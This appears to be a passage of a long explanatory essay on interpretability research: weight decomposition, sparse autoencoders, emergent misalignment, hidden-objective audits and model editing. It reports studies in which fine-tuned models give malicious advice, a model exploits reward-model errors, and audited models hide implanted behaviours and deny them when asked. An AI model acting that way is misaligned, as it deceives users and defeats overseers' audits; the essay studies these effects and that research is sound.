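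This version recovered the expected mechanisms in all three toy networks and in two harder ones on which the earlier method struggled. One of the harder networks adds a step that passes the hidden activations on unchanged. The three-colour example shows why such a step is difficult to divide. If it is split into red, green and blue parts, each of which reads its own colour's direction and writes it back, each part must work at two thirds of full strength for the three to add up to the whole step. When only red is present, the red part returns two thirds of it, and the green and blue parts supply the rest because their directions overlap with red's. At full strength, each part would handle its own colour correctly, but the three would add up to one and a half times the original weights, so no component of this step can belong to red alone.

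Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version to a small language model because they had become concerned that random removal was too weak a test. Two components might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone changes a great deal. A method that only ever removes them together would miss that both matter. The paper also describes a spurious decomposition in which every training example gets its own invented component, fitted to reproduce the output on that example. Only one of these components is needed at a time, and a final component makes them all sum to the network's weights, but the result is a lookup table that explains nothing about the network.

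Their method therefore requires the output to stay intact when unneeded subcomponents are removed, fully or partly, in any combination. Nobody can check every combination, so training includes an adversarial search for the removals that damage the output most. The lookup table fails this test because switching the other invented components back on would ruin the output.

The model had four layers and about 67 million weights. The team decomposed 28 million of these, leaving out the weights that convert text into activations or activations back into text. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many had a recognisable function. One became active on forms of the verb "to be" and similar verbs, and another on the word "it".

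The most interesting case for the argument about shared storage concerns attention, which a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. Each attention layer has several parallel units called heads, and in one layer of this model, several heads attended to the immediately preceding text. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to the interaction of two subcomponents that each spanned several heads. Among subcomponents of the same type, only removing one of these two greatly reduced attention to recent text. A weight component therefore corresponded to this function even though no head was dedicated to it.

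However, some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along the direction they read or opposite to it. When the team kept only the subcomponents that their method scored as having any importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

The adversarial search is a harsher test. The search chose what to remove from the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, and the team measured how far the model's predictions moved, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions. The result was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents completely changes the output. The team replies that complete robustness may be too much to ask, since an adversary can add up tiny interference effects that hardly ever coincide in practice. This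 seems reasonable if the aim is a short account of what the model usually does, but it gives less support to the claim that one component produced an action and the others played no part.

Cao and colleagues reached much larger models by relaxing the requirements on components. Their method pairs each component with one activation feature, and the feature's activity switches the component on. The components have to reproduce the output of the weight matrix they describe, but they don't have to add up to the matrix or keep working when arbitrary combinations of them are removed, because the team found that those requirements had mixed or negative effects.

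Cao and colleagues tested whether components were interpretable by showing a language model five texts, four on which one component was active and one from another component, and asking it to find the odd one out. For components from Gemma-2-2B, the middle-sized model they studied, the judge succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time, the rate for guessing, with their own run of Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Their largest model, Qwen-3-8B, has about eight billion weights, but they evaluated the method on only one table of weights in each model. The four-layer model therefore seems to be the largest language model that anyone has fully decomposed with methods of this kind.

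### Different runs find different parts

If a network contains a discrete code, two careful searches should find the same code. Searches with sparse autoencoders often don't. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders of different sizes learn different features, and Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that this also happens when autoencoders differ only in their random starting values.

Some of the variation with size may be harmless. Templeton and colleagues observed that the rarer a concept is, the larger an autoencoder has to be before it has a feature for that concept. A larger autoencoder may therefore describe the same underlying structure in more detail. Feature splitting is more of a concern because it replaces a general feature with narrow ones that the network may not use.

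Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting in transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. They matched the features of a small transcoder to those of one eight times as large, and 57% of the small one's features had more than one counterpart. In the same comparison of their weight subcomponents, also with an eightfold difference in capacity, the figure was 2.7%. The number of subcomponents in use also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 regardless of the method's capacity. The removal test explains both results. If the method split one subcomponent into several similar ones and marked only one as important, switching the others back on would make the output too large.

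When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the model again from a different random start, they found a similar number of subcomponents, but the subcomponents themselves differed. On average, each subcomponent had a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the most similar one in the other run, where 1 would mean they were identical and untrained subcomponents scored 0.01. The directions that subcomponents read from and wrote to matched better, at about 0.5. Transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, scored 0.81 or 0.61 depending on the type.

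One reason for the low score is that more than one decomposition sometimes meets the three demands equally well. For example, a step that passes two activations on unchanged can be divided into a subcomponent for each activation, or into one for their sum and another for their difference. Both divisions add up to the same step. If only one activation is present at a time, the first division is more minimal because it needs only one subcomponent per input. If both are always present, each division needs two subcomponents on every input, and neither is better.

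In that case, the runs would find different subcomponents with the same sum, and grouping the subcomponents that work together might remove the difference. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped them using a procedure they had not tuned carefully, and the similarity between runs was still only 0.32.

They suspect that there may be no single correct decomposition. Networks can learn well partly because many different settings of their weights work, and a network may likewise have many equally faithful decompositions. They care more about faithfulness than about agreement between runs. This may be the right priority for understanding how a model closes a bracket, but it leaves a lot unsettled about whether a model has a particular goal. If one faithful decomposition has a single component for pleasing users and another divides the same function among components that also do other things, then whether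 that goal has a basis of its own depends on the decomposition.

Researchers disagree on what a decomposition should reproduce. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes another method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which also finds directions in weight space but fits them to the gradients for individual examples instead of to the weights.

### When a feature can be identified

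A feature can be easy to read from a network's activations when its direction is known, yet impossible to identify when it isn't. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the two hidden activations in the colour example determine the colour uniquely as long as no more than two of red, green and blue are present. Reading the colour from them still requires knowing the three directions. A researcher studying a trained network usually knows neither the directions nor how many there are, and has to infer both from the activations.

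If every input contains only one colour, the activations lie along three lines from the centre, one in each colour's direction. A researcher can find the right features from these lines, but not which one is red or what counts as full strength.

If every input contains exactly two colours in equal amounts, red and green together give the activations (1/2, √3/2), which point in the opposite direction to blue. The other pairs behave in the same way, so the activations again lie along three directions, now those of yellow, magenta and cyan. A sparse autoencoder would recover these three because each input then needs one active feature instead of two. Its reconstruction could be nearly perfect even though none of its features would correspond to red, green or blue.

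Whether features can be identified therefore depends on the data as well as the network. Researchers can tell features from their combinations only if the features sometimes occur apart or in varied proportions. If a model's tendencies to please users and to agree with them were active together, in the same proportion, in every text examined, an autoencoder could not distinguish two features from one.

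Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale of six levels. Here it is applied to a feature for "this reply will please the user", with illustrative evidence for each level:

| Level | Claim | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about the feature | A classifier predicts better than chance which replies will please |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of readout recovers its value within a stated error | A linear readout gives the value to within 5% |
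| 3. Identification | The method has found the feature's own direction, apart from its order, sign and scale | Runs with different random starts agree on the direction |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves as before when the reconstruction replaces the activations | The model flatters as often as it did |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Suppressing the direction reduces flattery |
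| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes to which nobody fitted it | The model becomes blunt with a user who turns out to enjoy bluntness |

Meeting one level does not always imply meeting the levels below it. Templeton and colleagues altered the model's behaviour by changing features, which is evidence for the fifth level. The third remains open, because pushing activations along a nearby direction can have much the same effect. Shi and colleagues also report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting positions. On several common evaluations, these scored close to fully trained ones. A good score on such evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found directions the network uses.

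Measured differences between two networks can also be misleading. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, simulated pairs of networks that encode the same features along different random directions. Standard measures of similarity between the networks' activations were roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 features, two networks with identical features would score about 0.01. A pair that shared only some features could even score higher than a pair that shared all of them, if it had fewer features per dimension.

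When Liu and colleagues trained autoencoders to recover the known features, the similarity returned nearly to 1 as long as the features were sparse enough. Autoencoders without access to the true features only partly restored it. In existing vision and language models, recovered features also matched better across models than raw activations did.

This weakens the conclusion that Ramsey and colleagues drew from comparing Networks A and B, because two networks can contain the same features even when their individual units look unrelated. But the simulations don't resolve conflicts between two decompositions of one network, because nobody knows that network's true features in advance.

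### What a component must do to individuate a goal

To count as the basis of one goal, a component would first have to be stable across runs. The individual subcomponents can vary, because a function that needs two directions at once can be divided in many ways. But their combined effect should be the same, so that removing the subcomponents one run assigns to the goal of pleasing users also removes the effect of those another run assigns to it. The low similarity between runs gives no reason to expect this, but it does not rule it out, because two sets of weights can differ in many places and still have the same effect on the inputs a model receives.

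The component would also have to be *separately active*, meaning that it affects the output on some inputs where the components for other goals do not. Otherwise it could never be a fact that the model praised a poem to please the poet and not to end the conversation. The evidence for separate activity is mixed even for simple functions. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that lead their model to close an angle bracket. Fourteen were enough when all the others were switched off, but the prediction failed when an adversary chose how much of the rest to switch back on. For a shorter version of the same prompt, the set they selected to withstand an adversary had 162 subcomponents. A goal that draws on far more of a network might have no small set of components that is active by itself.

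Finally, the component's effects would have to be *predictable from its content*. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by hand. They found six subcomponents in one table of weights that became active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced the direction that one of these wrote with the direction for the letter "o", expecting the model to turn emoticons into surprised faces. The probability of an "o" rose, as predicted.

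The edit had side effects on other text. A conventional method that trains a small change to the weights had fewer side effects than the edit for the same success when it was given 947 examples. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects in the text around the emoticons but more elsewhere. The team had also picked a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. The result is therefore good evidence that a subcomponent's content can predict its effects in a favourable case, but it is little evidence of how often such cases occur.

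Predicting one effect of a component would not be enough to show that it grounds a goal. If a component made praise more likely for every user, including one who wants bluntness, it would be the basis of a habit of praising rather than of the goal of pleasing users, even if it was stable and active by itself.

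## What experiments show about trained goals that move together

Some researchers study a network's behaviour instead of its components, by training a language model to do one thing and recording what else changes. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also start to praise dictators. Whether two such behaviours could have separate bases depends on why they change together.

### Three reasons for joint change

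Suppose a developer trains a model to give careless medical advice, and it also starts to recommend crimes. Both behaviours may express a *broad trait*, a single disposition such as a tendency to answer as a malicious character would. They may instead be separate dispositions that depend on a *common component*, which training has altered. Or two unrelated features may *overlap*, so that strengthening one adds to the reading of the other.

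For example, suppose the feature for careless advice has the direction (1, 0) and the feature for recommending crimes has the direction (0.3, 0.95). Training that shifts the activations by (2, 0) raises the careless-advice reading by 2 and the crime reading by 0.6. A shift of (2, −0.63) would raise the careless-advice reading by the same amount and leave the crime reading unchanged. But under superposition, any shift that raises one feature's reading will generally change the reading of at least one other feature.

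The three explanations predict different results when researchers compare a model trained on careless advice with one trained on the other behaviour:

| Explanation | Directions along which the two models change | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Broad trait | Nearly the same | Removing the direction found in one model weakens the behaviour of both |
| Common component | Possibly different in later layers | Removing the component weakens both behaviours, while removing one later direction may weaken only one |
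| Overlap | Different, with some chance similarity | Removing the direction found in one model does little to the other |

Researchers remove a direction by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. Doing this in only one model doesn't distinguish a broad trait from overlap between features. If the model's criminal behavior increased because the careless-advice feature overlapped with the crime feature, removing the careless-advice direction would stop that increase too.

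What the side effects are is also a clue. Overlap depends on how a network happened to arrange its features, so it gives no reason to expect training on bad advice to mainly increase other kinds of wrongdoing.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that narrow training can have broad effects, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small dataset, using 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance.

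The control training used almost the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Features for the code itself therefore can't account for the spread of misalignment.

The effect also differs from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the fine-tuned models can still refuse directly harmful requests while giving more misaligned answers to open-ended questions.

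Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated correct and incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Only the incorrect advice produced broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

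They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer. Scores carry much less information than written examples, so the team suggested that training was drawing on a representation the model already had.

The security-course control does not work in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found that 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the effect depended on minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the responses differed in length. When they made the lengths comparable, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

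### A character the model already had

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the change with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations. They measured how much each of its 2.1 million features increased after fine-tuning on bad data, and selected 1,000 candidates. They then added each candidate's direction to the original model's activations and looked for misaligned answers, which left ten features with the strongest effects.

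The strongest of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its average activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Some of the reasoning models they trained by reinforcement learning wrote, in their reasoning before answering, that they were playing a "bad boy" persona.

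Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice also makes other misconduct more likely, which is fairly strong evidence for a broad trait. The team's explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character, which is more likely to give bad advice and to misbehave in other ways.

But the evidence suggests several related traits more than a single one. Several of the ten features concerned sarcasm or satire. Their directions were more similar to one another than those of random features, but they were not equivalent. Adding the toxic persona direction increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, while adding a satire direction could increase factual errors. Models trained on different bad data also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any model's pattern of misbehavior.

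When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Models fine-tuned on a larger share of bad data did give misaligned answers. A plausible interpretation is that training had changed the basis of a disposition before the test questions could elicit it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Changing a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text that would explain these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

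*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, uses a simpler method. They ran a model with an instruction to be evil and again with an instruction to be kind, and took the difference in its activations as the direction of the trait. Narrow fine-tuning moved models along such directions. This is also consistent with training strengthening a broad trait, but the direction found from instructions may not be the one that training strengthens.

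Nadaf ran a stricter test, identifying the candidate trait before any misaligned training. He showed the model the same response twice, with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless in one case and cautious in the other. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker. In each of four subject areas, he kept the four main directions of difference in the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The sets for different areas overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

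He then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The experiments cover only one model. The random directions may also have carried much less of the model's activity, so removing them may have disturbed the model less.

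When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering, misalignment fell by just 36%. The trait seems to have been necessary for misalignment to form in this model, but it may not be the whole basis of the misalignment afterward. The effect could also be smaller because removing the directions at this stage is a weaker intervention.

### Whether every model changes along the same direction

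If one trait explains emergent misalignment, models that learned it from different data should change along similar directions. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reported this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They computed each model's misalignment direction from differences in its average activations, and these directions mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another. They could also use a direction from one model to reduce misalignment in another.

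Training on different narrow tasks also seems to change the weights in similar ways. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior*, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found high cosine similarities between these changes. Models with weights partway between those of two misaligned models remained harmful, which suggests that training had found the same general solution for both tasks.

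Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity depends on the data. Soligo and colleagues had studied bad medical, financial and sports advice, which all have the same format. When Li and colleagues compared models trained on data in different formats, the similarity often vanished:

| Base model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
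|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical and bad financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Bad financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The effect of removing a direction also did not transfer between models. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its misaligned answers more frequent, while removing that model's own direction made them less frequent.

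A single direction for misalignment would not produce these results. A shared trait is still possible, because an average difference in activations can include style and content as well as the trait, and code and medical advice differ greatly in both. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on code also behaved least like the others, yet the toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model. The two sets of findings may differ partly because of their methods, since a sparse autoencoder can represent the trait and the format as separate features, while a single average combines them.

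Li and colleagues also dispute that the model adopts an evil persona wholesale. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question's activations were from the average activations for the training data. The farther away a question was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character did not show this pattern.

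Li and colleagues' results are a good objection to the claim that training switches one character for another in every situation. But a single disposition can still depend on its stimulus, so the results would also fit a malicious trait that becomes active in proportion to how closely a question resembles the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports something compatible with this. A model's activations before the narrow training predicted how misaligned it would be on particular questions, and the training changed its activations in similar ways for training and test questions.

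### Whether overlap can explain the spread

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues proposed in 2026 that the geometry of superposed features explains emergent misalignment. Nadaf tests a related view, which he calls *accumulation*, that training moves weights in directions that serve the narrow task, and some of those directions also affect unrelated behaviour. He prefers the view that the model treats bad advice as evidence about the speaker, and a reckless speaker is likely to be reckless on other subjects too.

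Some of his measurements support accumulation. He computed how the first training step on various texts would change a model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. Every real text he tried increased this preference, and ordinary harmless chat increased it slightly more than insecure code did. Presenting the code as insecure instead of educational made the increase only about 7% larger. Most of the first step's effect on this preference therefore has nothing to do with malice.

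However, that measures preference between fixed answers, and the difference between good and bad data is much larger in the answers models give. After training on bad data from four areas, 26.9% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.0% after training on the same amount of equally varied harmless data. If accidental overlap were the main cause, the harmless data would probably have had side effects of a similar size, though perhaps of other kinds.

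Nadaf also tested whether spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects would dilute its effect. Spreading the data raised the probability of misaligned answers more than adding together the weight changes from separate trainings did. This fits the view that varied examples are stronger evidence that the speaker is reckless. The result is fragile, though, because the effect reversed when he measured the difference between misaligned and aligned answers, and the rate of misaligned answers did not reliably exceed the average for training on one subject.

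Overall, the evidence favours a broad trait as the explanation for why the side effects are malicious. Overlap could still account for part of the general drift that any fine-tuning causes, and it might explain why trait directions are hard to identify precisely. When Chen and colleagues penalised a trait's direction during training to prevent the trait, the model came to represent it along other directions. Nadaf suggests that superposition may explain this, but he presents that as his own interpretation, not their finding.

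### Heads that several misaligned models share

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for a component that misaligned models have in common. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights: one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless sports recommendations. For each copy, they estimated a misalignment direction in layer 23. They then inserted the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far the activations moved along that direction.

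They ranked 368 heads in this way for each copy. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, although the copies were trained on different data. If the rankings had been random, all three top fives would have shared a head only about once in a thousand times.

Next, they restored each copy's five highest-ranked heads to the outputs they would have had in the original model, and left everything else as the fine-tuning had made it:

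| Training data | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning | With five selected heads restored | With five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so disturbing those layers does not by itself explain the effect. The answers remained coherent, but the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

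Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three common heads between copies. Restoring these heads to their original outputs in one copy reduced its preference for misaligned answers. Inserting the outputs of another copy's heads then reversed between 59% and 119% of that drop, on average. The common heads therefore seem to have a similar function, as well as the same location, in all three models.

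This is direct evidence of a common component, but it is equally consistent with one broad trait. The two researchers selected the heads because they moved activations towards a misalignment direction, so the heads might simply be how the model expresses that trait. If the heads joined separate dispositions, the three models should use them for different purposes, but the transplants suggest that they use them for the same one. All three datasets consist of advice, the kind of data on which Li and colleagues also found similar directions. A better test would be to check whether a model trained on insecure code uses the same heads.

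### Whether the narrow behaviour can exist alone

Even if one trait explains the spread, the narrow behaviour may have a basis of its own. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that a model can learn to give bad advice in one area without becoming broadly misaligned if training penalises it for changing its answers elsewhere. Without the penalty, training tends to find the general solution, which fits the bad advice more efficiently and is more stable when the weights change slightly.

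The narrow and general behaviours are different dispositions, and a network can have one without the other. Training usually produces the general one because it is easier to reach. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, hoping to reach a different solution. None of their successful runs both learned the task equally well and stayed clearly better aligned in general.

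Further training can also reduce broad misalignment more than the narrow habit of writing insecure code. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it a little more on correct data. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its broad misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. But afterwards, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

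Nadaf's result points the other way, because removing the persona directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The rate at which the model gave the bad advice it was being trained to give fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Giving reckless medical advice may be just one way of being reckless, in which case the behaviour would disappear with the trait. But he used the same alignment scores to measure both behaviours, so any change that improved all the model's answers would have lowered both figures. The directions might also carry the general ability to represent a bad character.

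The insecure-code habit therefore seems partly separable from the broad trait, while the bad-advice habit may not be. This makes sense if writing flawed code requires some specific knowledge about code, whereas giving bad advice in a familiar area requires little more than willingness.

### A hidden objective

None of these experiments shows that a misaligned model has a goal-disposition. The researchers scored models' answers to questions, but unlike Shapira and colleagues in their work on sycophancy, they did not change which actions would lead to the supposed outcome. A model that recommends robbing a bank might be playing a character who would say such things, without trying to cause a robbery.

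Samuel Marks and colleagues came closer to finding a goal in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They gave a model information about errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. The behaviours had little in common except that reward models were supposed to favour them.

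This resembles a broad trait, but the trait is a goal. What the model had read determined which behaviours the goal would produce, much as Stalnaker's account of desire requires. Accidental overlap would not explain why the new behaviours were the ones that reward models favour, according to what the model had read. The behaviours may share a component, since the model must use its knowledge of reward models in each case, but that knowledge alone would not lead it to exploit their errors.

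Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them discovered it. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. Identifying the objective by its content does not show which weights support it, whether it has a separate basis, or whether anyone could remove it without damaging the model's knowledge of reward models.

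*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection for such audits, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or having secret geopolitical loyalties. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked directly. The most effective auditing tools used other models to generate varied prompts. Auditing success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was implanted, and models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. So two models may have the same disposition by ordinary standards and still differ in how easily an investigator can find it.

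### The cheese and the corner

An older experiment on a much simpler network shows more clearly what it takes to separate two goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that navigates mazes shown as images. During training, the network was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always within the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

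Going to the corner usually meant going to the cheese, so the two tendencies went together throughout training. The network still learned to treat them differently. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the corner and the cheese, three distance measurements predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. It was more likely to pursue the cheese when the cheese was close.

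About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels. The researchers identified 11 channels whose activity followed the position of the cheese, and replaced their activations with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

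They could also redirect the network by setting one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to a large value. The network often went towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network probably also track the cheese's location.

These interventions changed where the network was heading, but they may not have changed its goal. A network that looks for the cheese in the wrong place is still pursuing cheese, just as a person who looks for their keys in the wrong room still wants the keys. The interventions seem to have altered the network's counterpart to a belief about where the cheese is.

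Another of their experiments has a similar limit. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but they found that this often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese. The network's tendency to pursue any cheese it did perceive may therefore have remained intact.

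The researchers also built a vector for the top-right corner, and adding it made the network more likely to go there. But adding the cheese vector did not make the network seek cheese more often, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, both effects occurred, and they were surprised that the two changes did not interfere.

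The two tendencies therefore have at least partly separate routes through this layer, even though the same network supports both and training never required it to distinguish them. This would be unexpected if both came from a single broad trait or if they overlapped strongly. The two may still share weights in earlier and later layers, since the network has to navigate the same walls wherever it is going.

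## How an edit to one behaviour spreads to others

Subtracting a cheese vector from the maze network changed its activations only while it was running. A change to the weights lasts and applies to every later input, including inputs unrelated to the behaviour the editor had in mind. How far the change spreads depends on how much the network's internal representations of the inputs overlap. For a single table of weights, a short calculation shows how far it spreads.

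### What one edit does to another input

A table of weights *W* turns a list of activations *k* into the list *Wk*. Researchers who edit language models often treat such a table as a memory, in which *k* is a *key* and *Wk* is the *value* stored under it. The key might stand for the Eiffel Tower, and the value for facts about it, such as its location in Paris.

Suppose an editor wants the key *kₑ* to return a new value *vₑ*. The value has to change by *d* = *vₑ* − *Wkₑ*, so the editor must add a table Δ*W* for which Δ*Wkₑ* = *d*. Many tables satisfy this. The one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

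Δ*W* = *d kₑ*ᵀ / (*kₑ* · *kₑ*).

Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number in *d* times the *j*th number in *kₑ*, divided by the squared length of *kₑ*. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give this formula as the simplest form of a well-known method for editing facts. When the same table acts on another key *k*, the value under that key changes by

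Δ*Wk* = *d* × (*kₑ* · *k*) / (*kₑ* · *kₑ*).

The fraction on the right is the overlap of the other key with the edited one. If both keys have length 1 and *d* lowers the amount of praise in a reply by 1, an overlap of 0.1 lowers the praise for the other key by 0.1. An overlap of −0.5 raises it by 0.5, so an edit meant to stop a model flattering poets would make it more flattering on inputs with that key. Only a key at right angles to *kₑ* keeps its old value. Doubling the other key's length at the same angle doubles the change.

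The side effect at the output of the edited table is always a scaled copy of the intended change. Later layers may turn it into something else, but an editor who adds "French" to one person's record should first check whether the edit also added "French" to other people's records.

Small overlaps add up over many edits, just as they do over many active features. If an editor makes 1,000 changes of the same size, and each edited key has an overlap of 0.03 with one key that should stay unchanged, the total disturbance to that key is about 0.95 times the size of one edit if the changes point in random directions, and 30 times if they all point the same way.

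### Removing one colour out of three

The earlier example of three colours sharing two dimensions shows when an editor can avoid side effects altogether. A unit with weights 0.5 and 0.87 responded with 0.5 to red, 0.5 to green and −1 to blue. Suppose an editor wants to remove the response to red and keep the other two.

Each colour's direction is minus the sum of the other two, so the unit's responses to red, green and blue always add up to 0. A linear edit therefore can't change one response without changing at least one of the others.

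The editor can choose where the side effect falls but cannot avoid it. The formula above changes the weights to 0 and 0.87, which raises the responses to green and blue by 0.25 each. The earlier change, to 0 and 0.58, left the response to green unchanged but raised the response to blue by 0.5.

A thresholded edit can change the output for red without changing it for green or blue. The editor adds a unit that takes the component of the activations along red's direction and applies a ReLU, then subtracts half of that unit's activity from the output. The unit's activity is 1 for red. It is 0 for green and blue because their overlap with red is −0.5 and the ReLU turns negative values into 0.

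| Colours present | Response before editing | Response the editor wants | After the linear edit | After the thresholded edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Blue | −1 | −1 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Green and blue | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Red and green | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The thresholded edit is exact when only one colour is present. When red and green appear together, green lowers the reading of red from 1 to 0.5, so the edit removes only half of what it should. Shi and colleagues describe a similar contrast between linear and ReLU methods for reading features.

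A more elaborate edit works when at most two colours are present. If *h₁* and *h₂* are the two activations, the amount of red is then ReLU(*h₁* + |*h₂*|/√3), which a few extra units can compute. When all three colours are present, no function of the activations gives the amount of red, because a dark red and a medium salmon produce the same activations but contain different amounts of red. Any edit that acts on these activations must therefore affect both shades in the same way.

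In a wide layer some overlaps are positive, and a ReLU alone does not remove them. Suppose the edited key has an overlap of 0.1 with each of many other keys. A unit that subtracts 0.2 from its reading before the ReLU does not respond to any one of them, but four together give a reading of 0.4 and switch the edit on when the edited key is absent. The unit also does not respond to the edited key when it is present at less than a fifth of its full strength. A thresholded edit therefore depends on keys rarely being present together, just as superposition does.

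### Editing facts in language models

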